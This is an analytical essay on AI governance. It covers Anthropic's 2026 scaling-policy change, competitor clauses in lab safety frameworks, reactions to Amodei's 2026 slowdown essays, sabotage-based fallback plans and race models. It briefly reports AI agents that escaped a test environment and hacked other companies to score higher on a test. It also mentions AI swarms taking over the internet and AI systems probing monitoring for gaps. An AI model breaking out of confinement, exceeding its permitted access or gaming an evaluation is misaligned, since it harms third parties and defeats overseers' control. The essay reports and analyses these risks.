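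The tests left plenty of room for such pressure. In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

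Karnofsky thinks a company that paused in this grey zone would look alarmist. Its competitors would probably find it easier to raise money and hire staff, and governments might not act. He accepts that pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, particularly if there were evidence that convinced other people. But he doesn't think anyone can specify those circumstances well enough in advance to make a binding promise.

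These two arguments support different remedies. If the problem is a company's motive to misjudge its own models, the company could keep its promise to pause and let outsiders decide when a model has crossed a threshold. The argument about careless rivals would apply even if the tests were perfect. So the case for dropping the promise depends mostly on whether a lone pause would do harm, which depends on how close the competitors are and how they would react.

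Anthropic could also have kept its promise until it became unbearable and then used the 2024 exception. Some people hoped that a company announcing "we are going ahead although this is dangerous" would shock governments into acting. Karnofsky expected almost no one to be alarmed. He feared other companies would learn that they could drop a safety commitment as soon as it became inconvenient, and thought a reasoned change made early would set a better example. He also thought governments could correctly learn from the new policy that they cannot leave safety to the companies.

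### How other companies wrote their clauses

Competitor clauses are as old as the frameworks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, suggested one in 2023 when it introduced the idea of a responsible scaling policy. The clause would let a developer continue building AI if its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and the developer had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But the developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own AI development was no longer safe.

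Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that the risks have changed. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause had drawn criticism. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

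Google DeepMind's clause is vaguer. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended some safeguards to the whole industry and warned that the company's own use of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It did not name an event that would release the company from them. A year later, Anthropic moved closer to its competitor's position by separating its own plans from its recommendations.

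The clauses also differ in how much a company has to admit when it uses one. Under METR's proposal, a developer would have to say that its own work was unsafe. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own systems. OpenAI promised only to acknowledge that it was making an adjustment. A company has a stronger reason to avoid using its clause if it has to admit to endangering the public than if it only has to announce a change of policy.

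On the other hand, OpenAI set a minimum level for its safeguards, which Anthropic's 2024 exception lacked, but that minimum depends on the careless rival's safeguards. If safeguards ran from 0 to 10 and the rival's were at 2, OpenAI could drop from 8 to 3 and still be more protective than the rival. The only other limit would be its promise not to meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI itself would judge whether it had kept that promise.

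### A game between two companies

A simple game illustrates why the wording of a clause could affect what rivals do. Two companies each choose whether to be careful or to race, and the table shows what a company earns from each choice.

| | If the other company is careful | If the other company races |
|---|---|---|
| Being careful | 4 | 0 |
| Racing | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the other company is careful. Being careful earns 4p on average, and racing earns 3p + 2(1 − p), which is 2 + p. Being careful is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3. Both companies would most like to be careful together, but either will race if it thinks the other is less than 2/3 likely to be careful.

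Suppose company A thinks there is a 60% chance that company B will be careful. Being careful would earn A 2.4 and racing would earn it 2.6, so it races. Then B publishes a clause like Anthropic's 2024 exception: "We will be careful, but we will lower our safeguards if you lower yours." If A believes this, and trusts B not to mistake care for racing, it can be certain that B will be careful as long as A is. Being careful would now earn A 4 and racing would earn it at most 3, so A decides to be careful.

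Now suppose B publishes the reverse, which is closer to Anthropic's 2026 policy: "We will raise our safeguards once we have strong evidence that you have raised yours." Until then, B races. Suppose A thinks that, if it is careful, it has a 40% chance of convincing B. For a careful A, p then falls from 60% to 40%, and being careful earns 1.6. Racing earns 2, because B will race as well, so A races.

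If each company could see what the other was doing, the two clauses would have the same effect, since B would always copy A. But B often can't tell what A is doing, and then it is careful under the first clause and races under the second. With these payoffs, the second clause gives A a reason to be careful only if A has a better than even chance of convincing B that it is being careful. Inspections and detailed safety reports could raise that chance, so they are especially important for a company that waits for proof before strengthening its safeguards.

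The effect also depends on what A believed beforehand. If A had assumed that B would race whatever happened, the second clause would raise p from zero to 40%, which is an improvement but still not enough to make A careful.

If B waits for evidence of racing before responding, it might still wrongly accuse A. Suppose B would notice 40% of the time if A raced, so that racing gives A 2.6 on average. A is then better off being careful unless B would mistake its care for racing more than 35% of the time. OpenAI's promise to confirm rigorously that the risks have changed is a sensible protection against such mistakes.

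Karnofsky doubts that mistrust is the main obstacle in the real industry. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as a chance to overtake. In the game, that is like raising the reward for racing against a careful company from 3 to 5. Racing is then the better choice at every value of p, so reassurance alone achieves nothing. The first clause could still work as a threat, but only if B would notice racing more than a third of the time. So if Karnofsky is right about these companies, neither a friendlier clause from Anthropic nor a promise to pause would do much to restrain them.

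Both kinds of clause become more fragile as the number of companies grows. OpenAI may lower its requirements because of a single careless developer. If it has four rivals, each with an independent 20% chance of being careless, there is a 59% chance that at least one is. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors fails in the same cases. Under either clause, the least careful company can determine what the others do, which Anthropic says it wants to avoid.

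### Did the change give others an excuse?

Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's new policy, but became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three choices. It could keep its promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would give it a motive to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could openly drop the promise and publish more about its risks. They preferred the third, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

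They still worried that other companies might copy Anthropic. Eleven had adopted similar frameworks, many of them modelled on Anthropic's. If Anthropic now considered its old promises unrealistic, these companies could use that as an excuse to weaken their own without publishing anything in return. Anthropic believes that its first policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt frameworks within months, so companies may also follow it when it withdraws promises.

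Williams and Freund were making a forecast and did not name a company that had already done this. The 2026 policy is also unlikely to have made competitor clauses acceptable, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both published theirs a year earlier. Anthropic's 2024 footnote came before both and may have helped, but all three companies could have taken the idea from METR. They also faced the same commercial pressure, which would have given them a reason to write such clauses even if nobody had suggested it.

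Mowshowitz was more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He was glad that Anthropic had announced the change before it needed to break its promise. But he thought that if a company with its reputation endorsed the logic of racing, others would become less willing to make sacrifices for safety, and people who wanted to go ahead regardless would feel emboldened. In his reading, Anthropic had gone from making an exception for emergencies to holding back only if every relevant competitor did too.

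Mowshowitz quotes one reaction that seems to show racing becoming respectable. The AI safety researcher known as davidad praised Anthropic's decision and wrote that, in 2026, racing was the right move, both for profit and for the prospects of most people alive. Davidad thought voluntary commitments had made sense in 2024, when they might have led to an agreement between countries, but that such an agreement was no longer plausible. Since these reasons were political, Anthropic's new policy may not have changed davidad's mind, but it gave davidad a respected company to praise for acting on this view.

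Mowshowitz's other complaint was about trust. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, but some employees had described the promise to pause as binding. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, recalled more than a dozen such conversations. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supported the new policy, agreed that the company and many of its staff had made the early commitments sound much firmer than they turned out to be, and thought this deserved criticism. Habryka thought Anthropic was right to abandon an unworkable policy but should still answer for breaking its word.

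A company with a record of breaking promises will find it harder to reassure its rivals with new ones, and this does the most damage when the companies already distrust each other. In the game's first clause, B promises to be careful unless it sees A racing. We again assume that B would notice racing 40% of the time, but A now doubts that B means what it promises. If A would otherwise put the chance that B is careful at 60%, being careful becomes A's better choice once it sees a 12.5% chance that B is sincere. If A would otherwise put B's chance of being careful at 30%, the required chance of sincerity rises to 44%.

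Dropping the promise also removed a fixed trigger for stopping. Chris Painter of METR liked the new emphasis on public reporting, but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. When a company reaches a threshold that forces it to stop, that makes news on a particular day, and politicians and rivals have to react. A report that describes slightly more risk than the last one is much easier to ignore, even if it is more accurate.

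Whether Anthropic's fallback makes racing respectable may depend largely on what the company says alongside it. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Any rival's chief executive could use the same sentence to justify going faster. That would be much harder if the sentence always came with a demand that governments stop everyone at once, because a company that quoted it would be admitting that it should be stopped too.

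Anthropic reasoned that no company can be safe alone, and Williams and Freund thought this required it to campaign harder than it had for rules that bind every company. They also thought Anthropic could have made more promises of its own with little sacrifice. For example, it could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it released its most capable models.

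A reader of Karnofsky's explanation went further, objecting that Anthropic treated political will as something outside its influence. The reader wanted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to say publicly that a pause was possible and desirable, and that the world should work towards it as its main plan. Later in 2026, Amodei published essays calling for a slowdown, but he did not ask for a general pause.

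## How were the 2026 calls to slow down understood?

Amodei was among the AI executives who called for a slowdown in 2026, and he was unusually open about what his company would do without one. Officials, journalists and campaigners replied within days. Their replies are rare evidence of how real audiences understand a main plan and a fallback when they hear both at once.

### How a fallback became the main plan

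On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a locked test environment. The agents had hacked at least two other companies, including the AI firm Hugging Face, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its own model training. He later said the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

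A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI endorsed the letter, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). So in July the slowdown was still the fallback. Companies would carry on as before, and governments would have the means to slow them if things went wrong.

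On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Mok's *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (2026) dates the public argument from that resignation. Four days after it, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for an immediate slowdown. Amodei gave two reasons: AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

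*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all publicly agreed by that evening. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had already disagreed.

The fallback had become the main plan in less than seven weeks. Publishing it as a fallback evidently didn't prevent this and may have helped, since the executives already knew that many of their own staff would support them. But the hacking and the faster progress might have persuaded the executives even without the letter.

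### What Amodei promised and what he ruled out

The September essay set out three steps, only the first of which Anthropic could take alone. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access an employee has, so that they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments. The second was for AI companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on speed, which would need government support because some forms of cooperation are legally difficult. The third was for democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones, while the United States kept its controls on chip exports to China. Amodei added that the steps did not have to happen in order, and that pacing did not mean halting training.

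In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thought that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI would bring great benefits, and that people could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

The new essay asked for legislation, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait on its own, as an experiment, and delay one pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training a model, by six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), published the next day, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities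 by only two or three days, because other research would continue in the meantime. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. An audience that judges a company's sincerity by what it gives up could easily misjudge both measures, because the six-week delay sounds like the larger sacrifice.

On 6 December Amodei partly corrected the impression that he opposed every pause. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports a post in which he rejected a pause by the United States alone and said the chance of China joining a global one was "very low", but that "we should try". This position is easier to defend than the November sentence, because a verified pause that included China would not let an authoritarian state get ahead. He still doubted that such a pause could last. According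 to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026), he preferred a mix of national rules, chip controls and limits on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one).

News outlets had to fit this into a headline, and two accurate headlines gave opposite impressions of Amodei's position. Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026) presented him as a supporter of a pause, while AsiaOne's headline made him sound like an opponent.

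### Washington

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers and was the White House "AI czar" until March, answered the first essay within a day. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the companies to go ahead and slow down, arguing that because they were the frontier, they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. But he accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law to form a "cartel", and he opposed an approval process for new models, arguing that the law already makes companies pay for harm their products cause. He told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

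After the second essay, Sacks criticized a proposal that safety rules should cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Training the leading models takes about 100 times as many, so he expected the rules to burden smaller developers and help the richest companies, as EconoTimes reported in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Together with his talk of a cartel, this amounts to a charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve itself.

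Sacks thought the danger was exaggerated and the companies were self-interested. He never argued that the slowdown was hopeless because Amodei had admitted it might fail, and he would probably have said the same if Amodei had published no fallback. He advised the companies to slow down voluntarily, which did not address their fear of losing ground by slowing down alone. Still, the advice was awkward for Anthropic, which could have offered to do more by itself than let in evaluators.

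Trump played down the calls for government action the day after the essay, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". He is unlikely to have got this view from Amodei. His administration later did more than the remark suggested. Amodei noted in November that the White House had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and that its Accord on Super Intelligence had recommended outside evaluators across the industry. Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, already had a meeting planned for 24 September with AI on the agenda, so the essay may deserve little of the credit. But if the essay implied that cooperation with China was hopeless, the White House did not act on that view.

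Amodei asked members of Congress for laws that would slow American companies down and for three bills meant to hold China back, which Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Congress could pass only the China bills and still say it was following Anthropic's advice. That is a more practical danger than discouragement, because voters usually accept restrictions on a rival more readily than restrictions on a domestic industry.

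### Beijing

Chinese officials responded mainly to the first essay's warning that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and to its call for Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of Chinese hands. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" presented as concern for global safety. The Commerce Ministry called it "further proof" that the United States wanted technological hegemony, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

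The *Global Times* also interviewed three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, objected that Amodei was openly trying to widen the American lead while admitting that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, of an institute in Shenzhen, thought that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business. Liu's point may explain why a ministry answered one executive's essay as though it were American policy.

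Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, described the difficulty more neutrally to ABC News. She asked what cooperation would look like if the United States wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting China's access to computing power.

Beijing's reaction is the best evidence in this episode that publishing a fallback can spoil the main plan. The essay included chip controls partly to protect the United States if China refused to cooperate, and Chinese officials took them as its real purpose. But the phrase "further proof" suggests that the ministry had already made up its mind. Days before the essay, American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of maliciously distilling American models, and the ministry had replied that the United States wanted a monopoly. The chip controls were also existing policy, so leaving them out of the essay would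 not have hidden them.

Beijing did not reject the subject of AI safety either. Guo called on all parties to work together, and the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI risks. Noah Smith, an economics blogger, argued in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) that people who want a slowdown now need to get China properly scared too. He thus treated China's reluctance as something evidence might change.

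### Critics and campaigners

The Patriot Post, a conservative opinion site, did take the essay as an admission that its plan would fail. *AI* (2026) said that Amodei's argument explained why slowing down was "nearly impossible". Amodei had argued that commercial competition drives companies to take risks and that China might not cooperate, so a reader could reach that conclusion whether or not he offered a fallback plan. He could not have left these obstacles out, because they are his reasons for wanting governments to step in.

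Distrust of the speaker was much more common. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing the manifestos of technology executives, agreed with Amodei about the race to the bottom. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei was evidently not worried enough to delay the sale. He also rejected Amodei's comparison between evaluators inside AI companies and supervisors inside banks, because banks take their supervisors seriously when the government can punish the banks, and METR can't punish anyone.

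Karpf, who wants more regulation, and Sacks, who wants less, both suspected that a company that asks for rules will write them to suit itself. The political theorist Hélène Landemore had a similar worry, and in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed leaving the decision to a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments.

People who work on AI risk mostly welcomed the essays but thought Anthropic was still racing. Amodei describes its strategy as a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that careful practices are possible and rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic is running two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence, and drawing its rivals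 into both. His criticism reflects the fear that a cautious company makes racing respectable, though he blames Anthropic's long-standing strategy more than anything new in the essays.

A milder version of the same effect appears in Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), an essay that is otherwise critical of Amodei. Bauschard first grants that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, then asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Even some of Amodei's critics now accept that nobody can stop alone. Many people believed this before September, but Amodei, who heads a company known for caution, has probably made the claim more widely accepted by repeating it.

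### Pausing before or after the talks

Lifland supported much of the second essay, including evaluators inside companies and the waiting period, but he put the options in a different order. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks it should resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race regardless, and even then as slowly as it can without losing to China. This last course is Plan B in *AI 2040*.

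| | Amodei | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| What the United States does first | Slows its companies down and keeps developing AI | Pauses AI research and development |
| Role of a deal with China | Worth seeking alongside the other steps | The main aim |
| Measures to slow China down | In force from the start | Part of the fallback |
| If China refuses | Domestic limits and chip controls continue | Development resumes as slowly as possible |
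| Extra time needed for safety | A year or two would greatly reduce the risk | Many years |

Amodei and Lifland's colleagues hardly differ on the odds of an agreement with China. Amodei calls the chance that China would join a pause "very low", and Lifland's colleagues put the chance of a deal at 5 to 20%. They disagree mostly about the last row, how much time safety needs. If one or two extra years are enough, the United States might be able to slow down that long without China catching up, and a deal would be helpful but not essential. If safety takes many years, no lead is long enough, and a deal is still the best hope even though it is unlikely.

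Beijing's choice between a slowdown deal and racing can depend on whether the chip controls are tied to that choice. Suppose it values a deal at 5 and racing at 6, and the controls lower the value of any option they apply to by 2. If they apply in either case, a deal is worth 3 and racing 4, so Beijing races. If they apply only when it races, a deal is worth 5 and racing 4, so it accepts the deal. Amodei's order can still work if China would need the chips much less during a slowdown. If the controls reduce the value of a deal by 1 and of racing by 3, a deal is worth 4 and racing 3, so Beijing accepts even though the controls are never lifted.

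Lifland's pause is also meant to convince Beijing that Washington wants a deal, in a way that essays can't. Suppose Chinese officials see a 20% chance that Washington is sincere. Friendly words are easy to offer, so perhaps 90% of sincere governments would offer them, and 60% of insincere ones. Hearing them would raise the officials' estimate only to 27%. A pause gives up part of the American lead, so perhaps half of sincere governments would try one, but only 5% of insincere ones. Seeing a pause would raise the estimate to 71%.

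This plan is weak because China could keep talking while it caught up. Lifland's trigger for resuming is a judgement about Chinese intentions and has no set date, and each month of talks would use up a month of the American lead. Officials in Washington who agree with Trump that the winner takes everything would see that immediately. The promise to resume "without losing to China" may reassure them, but Chinese officials can also read it. At least the promise depends on an explicit "if, and only if", so Beijing can see what it would have to do to prevent the race.

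The order of steps in Amodei's plan is easier for Washington to accept because it would let the US slow down without giving up its lead. It also gives officials less reason to take political risks for a deal with China, since the rest of the plan goes ahead without one.

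## What could rivals learn from a published fallback?

Lifland's proposal may change what Chinese officials expect from Washington, but it doesn't help them build better AI or attack an American data centre. Other fallback plans contain lead times, precautions a company might drop, or ways to hold a rival back, some of which would be more useful to a competitor.

### What a plan gives away

| Content | Example | What a rival gains |
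|---|---|---|
| Goals | A government says it would prefer a treaty | A better idea of whether a bargain is possible |
| Triggers | It says it will resume AI development if talks fail | Knowledge of how far it can go before anything happens |
| Resources | It says its companies are nine months ahead | An estimate of how long the other side can afford to wait |
| Methods | It describes how it would slow a competitor | A list of things to protect |
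| Weak points | A company says which safeguards it would drop first | A place to apply pressure |

Goals are usually safe to publish, since a rival that doesn't know them may assume the worst. Weak points are the most dangerous to publish because they are most useful to people who want to exploit them, although a friendly critic might suggest a fix. Disclosing resources can help or hurt. A rival that learns it is nine months behind may give up hope of winning, but it also learns that it could overtake the leader during a pause of more than nine months.

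How much rivals could learn also depends on who wrote the plan. Greenblatt works for a non-profit, and a foreign government could roughly estimate the lead times in his ladder by comparing the models that each country's companies release. His plan might still give a rival a new idea. When a government publishes the true size of its lead, or a company announces which safeguards it would drop, rivals learn something they could otherwise only guess. AI systems may also read published plans, which matters most for plans to catch a misaligned system.

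### Avoiding a trigger, or pulling it

Suppose two governments have agreed to slow AI development, and one announces that it will leave the agreement if any company in the other country trains a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations. A company that wants to move as fast as possible without ending the agreement will stop at 9 × 10²⁶ and make up the difference with better algorithms. If a company wants the agreement to collapse, it can go slightly over the limit or spread a false report that another company has.

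Sometimes the plan's author wants rivals to avoid the trigger. If the trigger is an AI system that can automate AI research, a company that never builds one avoids both the danger and the penalty. But if the trigger is only a proxy for the danger, such as a number of calculations used to estimate what a model can do, a company can avoid the penalty and still create the danger. A vaguer trigger is harder to evade, but then a well-meaning rival can't tell what to avoid.

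To guard against people who set off a trigger on purpose, a government can promise to confirm any breach before it acts and to answer a small breach with a small response. One faked report could then cause a dispute without ending the agreement.

### The Plan B in AI 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* contrasts its slowdown deal with four alternatives, of which Chinese officials have most reason to study Plan B. It builds on the scenario's Plan C, in which American companies race China but accept modest safety rules. Those rules can slow the companies by only a few months, because a longer delay would let China overtake them. Plan B is meant to gain more time by also holding back Chinese AI, including by sabotage.

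The United States can slow down for longer without losing its lead if China slows down too. Suppose the United States has a lead worth six months of progress and slows its companies to half speed. If China continues at full speed, the lead lasts 12 months. If China slows by a quarter, the gap closes half as fast and the lead lasts 24 months. If China also slows to half speed, the lead never runs out.

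The scenario's authors don't recommend Plan B. In their short account of it, the president forms a coalition of allies, brings American AI development into one government project and gradually escalates the conflict with China. By 2031 China is close to superintelligence anyway, and the president has to choose between handing control to AI systems and going to war. They would advise refusing both and looking for something better. They think even a well-run Plan B would be worse than a deal or a shutdown, and that a badly run one would turn into Plan D, an all-out race.

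Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the conflict in this story starts because negotiations fail, which happens because the United States won't let China check American compliance. Plan B is therefore also a warning to Washington about what could follow if it refuses inspections. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends so much on American progress that slowing American progress would slow China's too. If he is right, ordinary regulation would achieve some of what Plan B seeks through sabotage, without the risk of war.

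### What Beijing might conclude

An official in Beijing who read Plan B alongside the offer of a deal could be somewhat reassured. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post by a METR employee, points out that making all AI research public would require the United States to give up much of its lead over China. People who cared only about an American victory would be unlikely to choose that as their main plan.

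But the official might also expect Washington to adopt the threat and drop the offer. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that Washington is most likely to reject the concessions most likely to attract China, such as access to algorithms and time for Chinese companies to catch up. Without them, he thinks, a deal would look to Beijing "less like arms control than technologically enforced containment". An official who agreed with Friedman would conclude that Plan B was the part of the document to prepare for.

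Such a bargain can work in theory. *The IAEA Solution*, a GovAI paper, describes pacts that need no outside enforcement, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. But when the rewards for coming first are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too wide nor too narrow. A fallback that changes the gap can therefore affect whether a deal is possible.

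Plan B also tells China how dangerous its authors think it is to be slightly behind. In a discussion called *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, one of them conceded that China would have much less reason to want a deal if it caught up, or if it didn't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. Publishing Plan B may alert China to that danger, but China could respond by hurrying to catch up instead of negotiating.

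A government that expects sabotage might also hide some of its chips. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare to inspectors, and the deal depends on this. If China hid another 5% of its computing power, inspectors enforcing a later deal would have about six times as much to find. So fear of the fallback could make the main plan harder to carry out even if nobody used the fallback.

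The race model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests a further danger. In the model, when rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up, but when they are very hostile, a capable laggard may cut corners on safety while it is still behind. Plan B would keep China close behind and give it new reasons for hostility, which are roughly the conditions in which the model predicts this risk.

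These dangers come mainly from carrying out Plan B or from China believing that Washington will. Chinese planners must have considered American sabotage long before July 2026, so a non-profit's scenario probably added little to what they knew, though it would add much more if a senior American official endorsed it. Even without such an endorsement, Beijing may mistake such documents for policy, as the Commerce Ministry seemed to do with Amodei's essay.

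### Plans that rivals need to know about

Some fallback plans work by deterrence and would be useless if nobody knew about them. Burglar alarms are similar. The company puts a sign on the front gate but keeps the location of the sensors secret. Much of the alarm's value comes from the sign, because the owner would rather deter burglars than catch them.

Suppose a government values winning an AI race at 10, expects to lose 5 if a rival sabotages its project, and values a slower, agreed pace at 2. It will race unless it thinks the chance of sabotage is above 53%. If the rival has prepared for sabotage but kept quiet, the government might estimate the chance at 30% and race. The rival would then have to carry out an attack that a public threat might have made unnecessary.

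Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made this kind of threat the centre of *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. If a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, and because states know this, none of them tries. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think AI projects are so easy to disrupt that the great powers are already in this situation, whether or not they have said so. They want states to make clear what would provoke a response, so that nobody provokes one by mistake.

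The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on where that line is. Outsiders can see a missile launch, but an AI project might advance from useful to dominant over several months without any single step they would notice. Sabotage also usually delays a project instead of ending it, so a determined government could rebuild and try again. And the threat has to be more certain as the prize grows. If winning were worth 100 in the example above, the government would race unless it thought the chance of sabotage was above 93%. People who expect superintelligence to decide the future of the world should therefore find MAIM less dependable than people who expect a smaller advantage.

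MIRI has analysed a similar future, "Threat of Sabotage", in which countries keep AI at safe levels by threatening to interfere with each other's projects. It treats this as one possible scenario and asks what would have to be true for it to last, and whether the world could move to something better. MIRI itself prefers an off-switch and then a halt.

A weakness of this scenario is that countries would respond to threats to their own power, which are only loosely related to the danger of losing control of AI. A misaligned system that seemed to give its makers no military advantage might not alarm anyone. The scenario also has no obvious end. Under a halt, governments could agree to resume once researchers had learned how to proceed safely, but under mutual threats, the first country to resume would risk an attack even if it could proceed safely, because its rivals would still fear what it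 could do with the AI it built. The threats would be more useful for keeping the situation stable while governments negotiated.

*AI 2040* builds a threat of this kind into its main plan and calls it mutually assured compute destruction. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes it as a version of MAIM. Computing power would keep growing during the slowdown, so if the deal broke down after some years, the two sides might race with 10 or even 100 times as much as they had at the start. To prevent this, each side would be able to destroy the data centres that the other had built since the deal. Each might hold a kill switch for the other's data centres, or the data centres might be built in third countries, where destroying them need not kill anyone or start a war. In the scenario, America builds in Mongolia and China builds in Canada. A breakdown would then return both sides to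 roughly where they began, so neither would gain much by causing one. This fallback can discourage cheating only if both sides know about it from the start.

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson doubts that this threat would be reliable enough. Each side would have to detect cheating by an opponent that might have millions of expert-level AI systems looking for gaps in the monitoring. Each side would also have to act fast, since even a few days could be too long if the cheating side had already disabled its kill switches and was ready to defend its data centres with troops. Davidson suggests that AI systems everywhere should have guardrails against helping anyone evade the monitoring, and that neither side should keep forces anywhere near its own data centres abroad.

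False alarms are a problem too. If the monitoring had a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a violation in any month, the chance of at least one false report over ten years would be 70%. Each side would need time to check a report before destroying anything, and Davidson worries that they wouldn't have that time.

### Is it safer not to know how strong a rival is?

The best-known formal argument for secrecy is about capabilities. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster. A team's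 payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if another team wins safely. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing.

Suppose two teams have a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 1, so each thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If neither knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose complete safety. Cutting safety by one percentage point would raise a team's chance of winning and its chance of causing a disaster by the same amount, about half a point, so the team would gain nothing.

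Now suppose the teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2. If each knows only its own capability, its best choice is a safety level of half that capability. The stronger team chooses 0.75 and wins, with a 25% risk of disaster. If both know both capabilities, the stronger team sees that its rival could score 1.2 by abandoning safety. To be sure of winning, it has to score at least 1.2, so it cuts its safety to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%.

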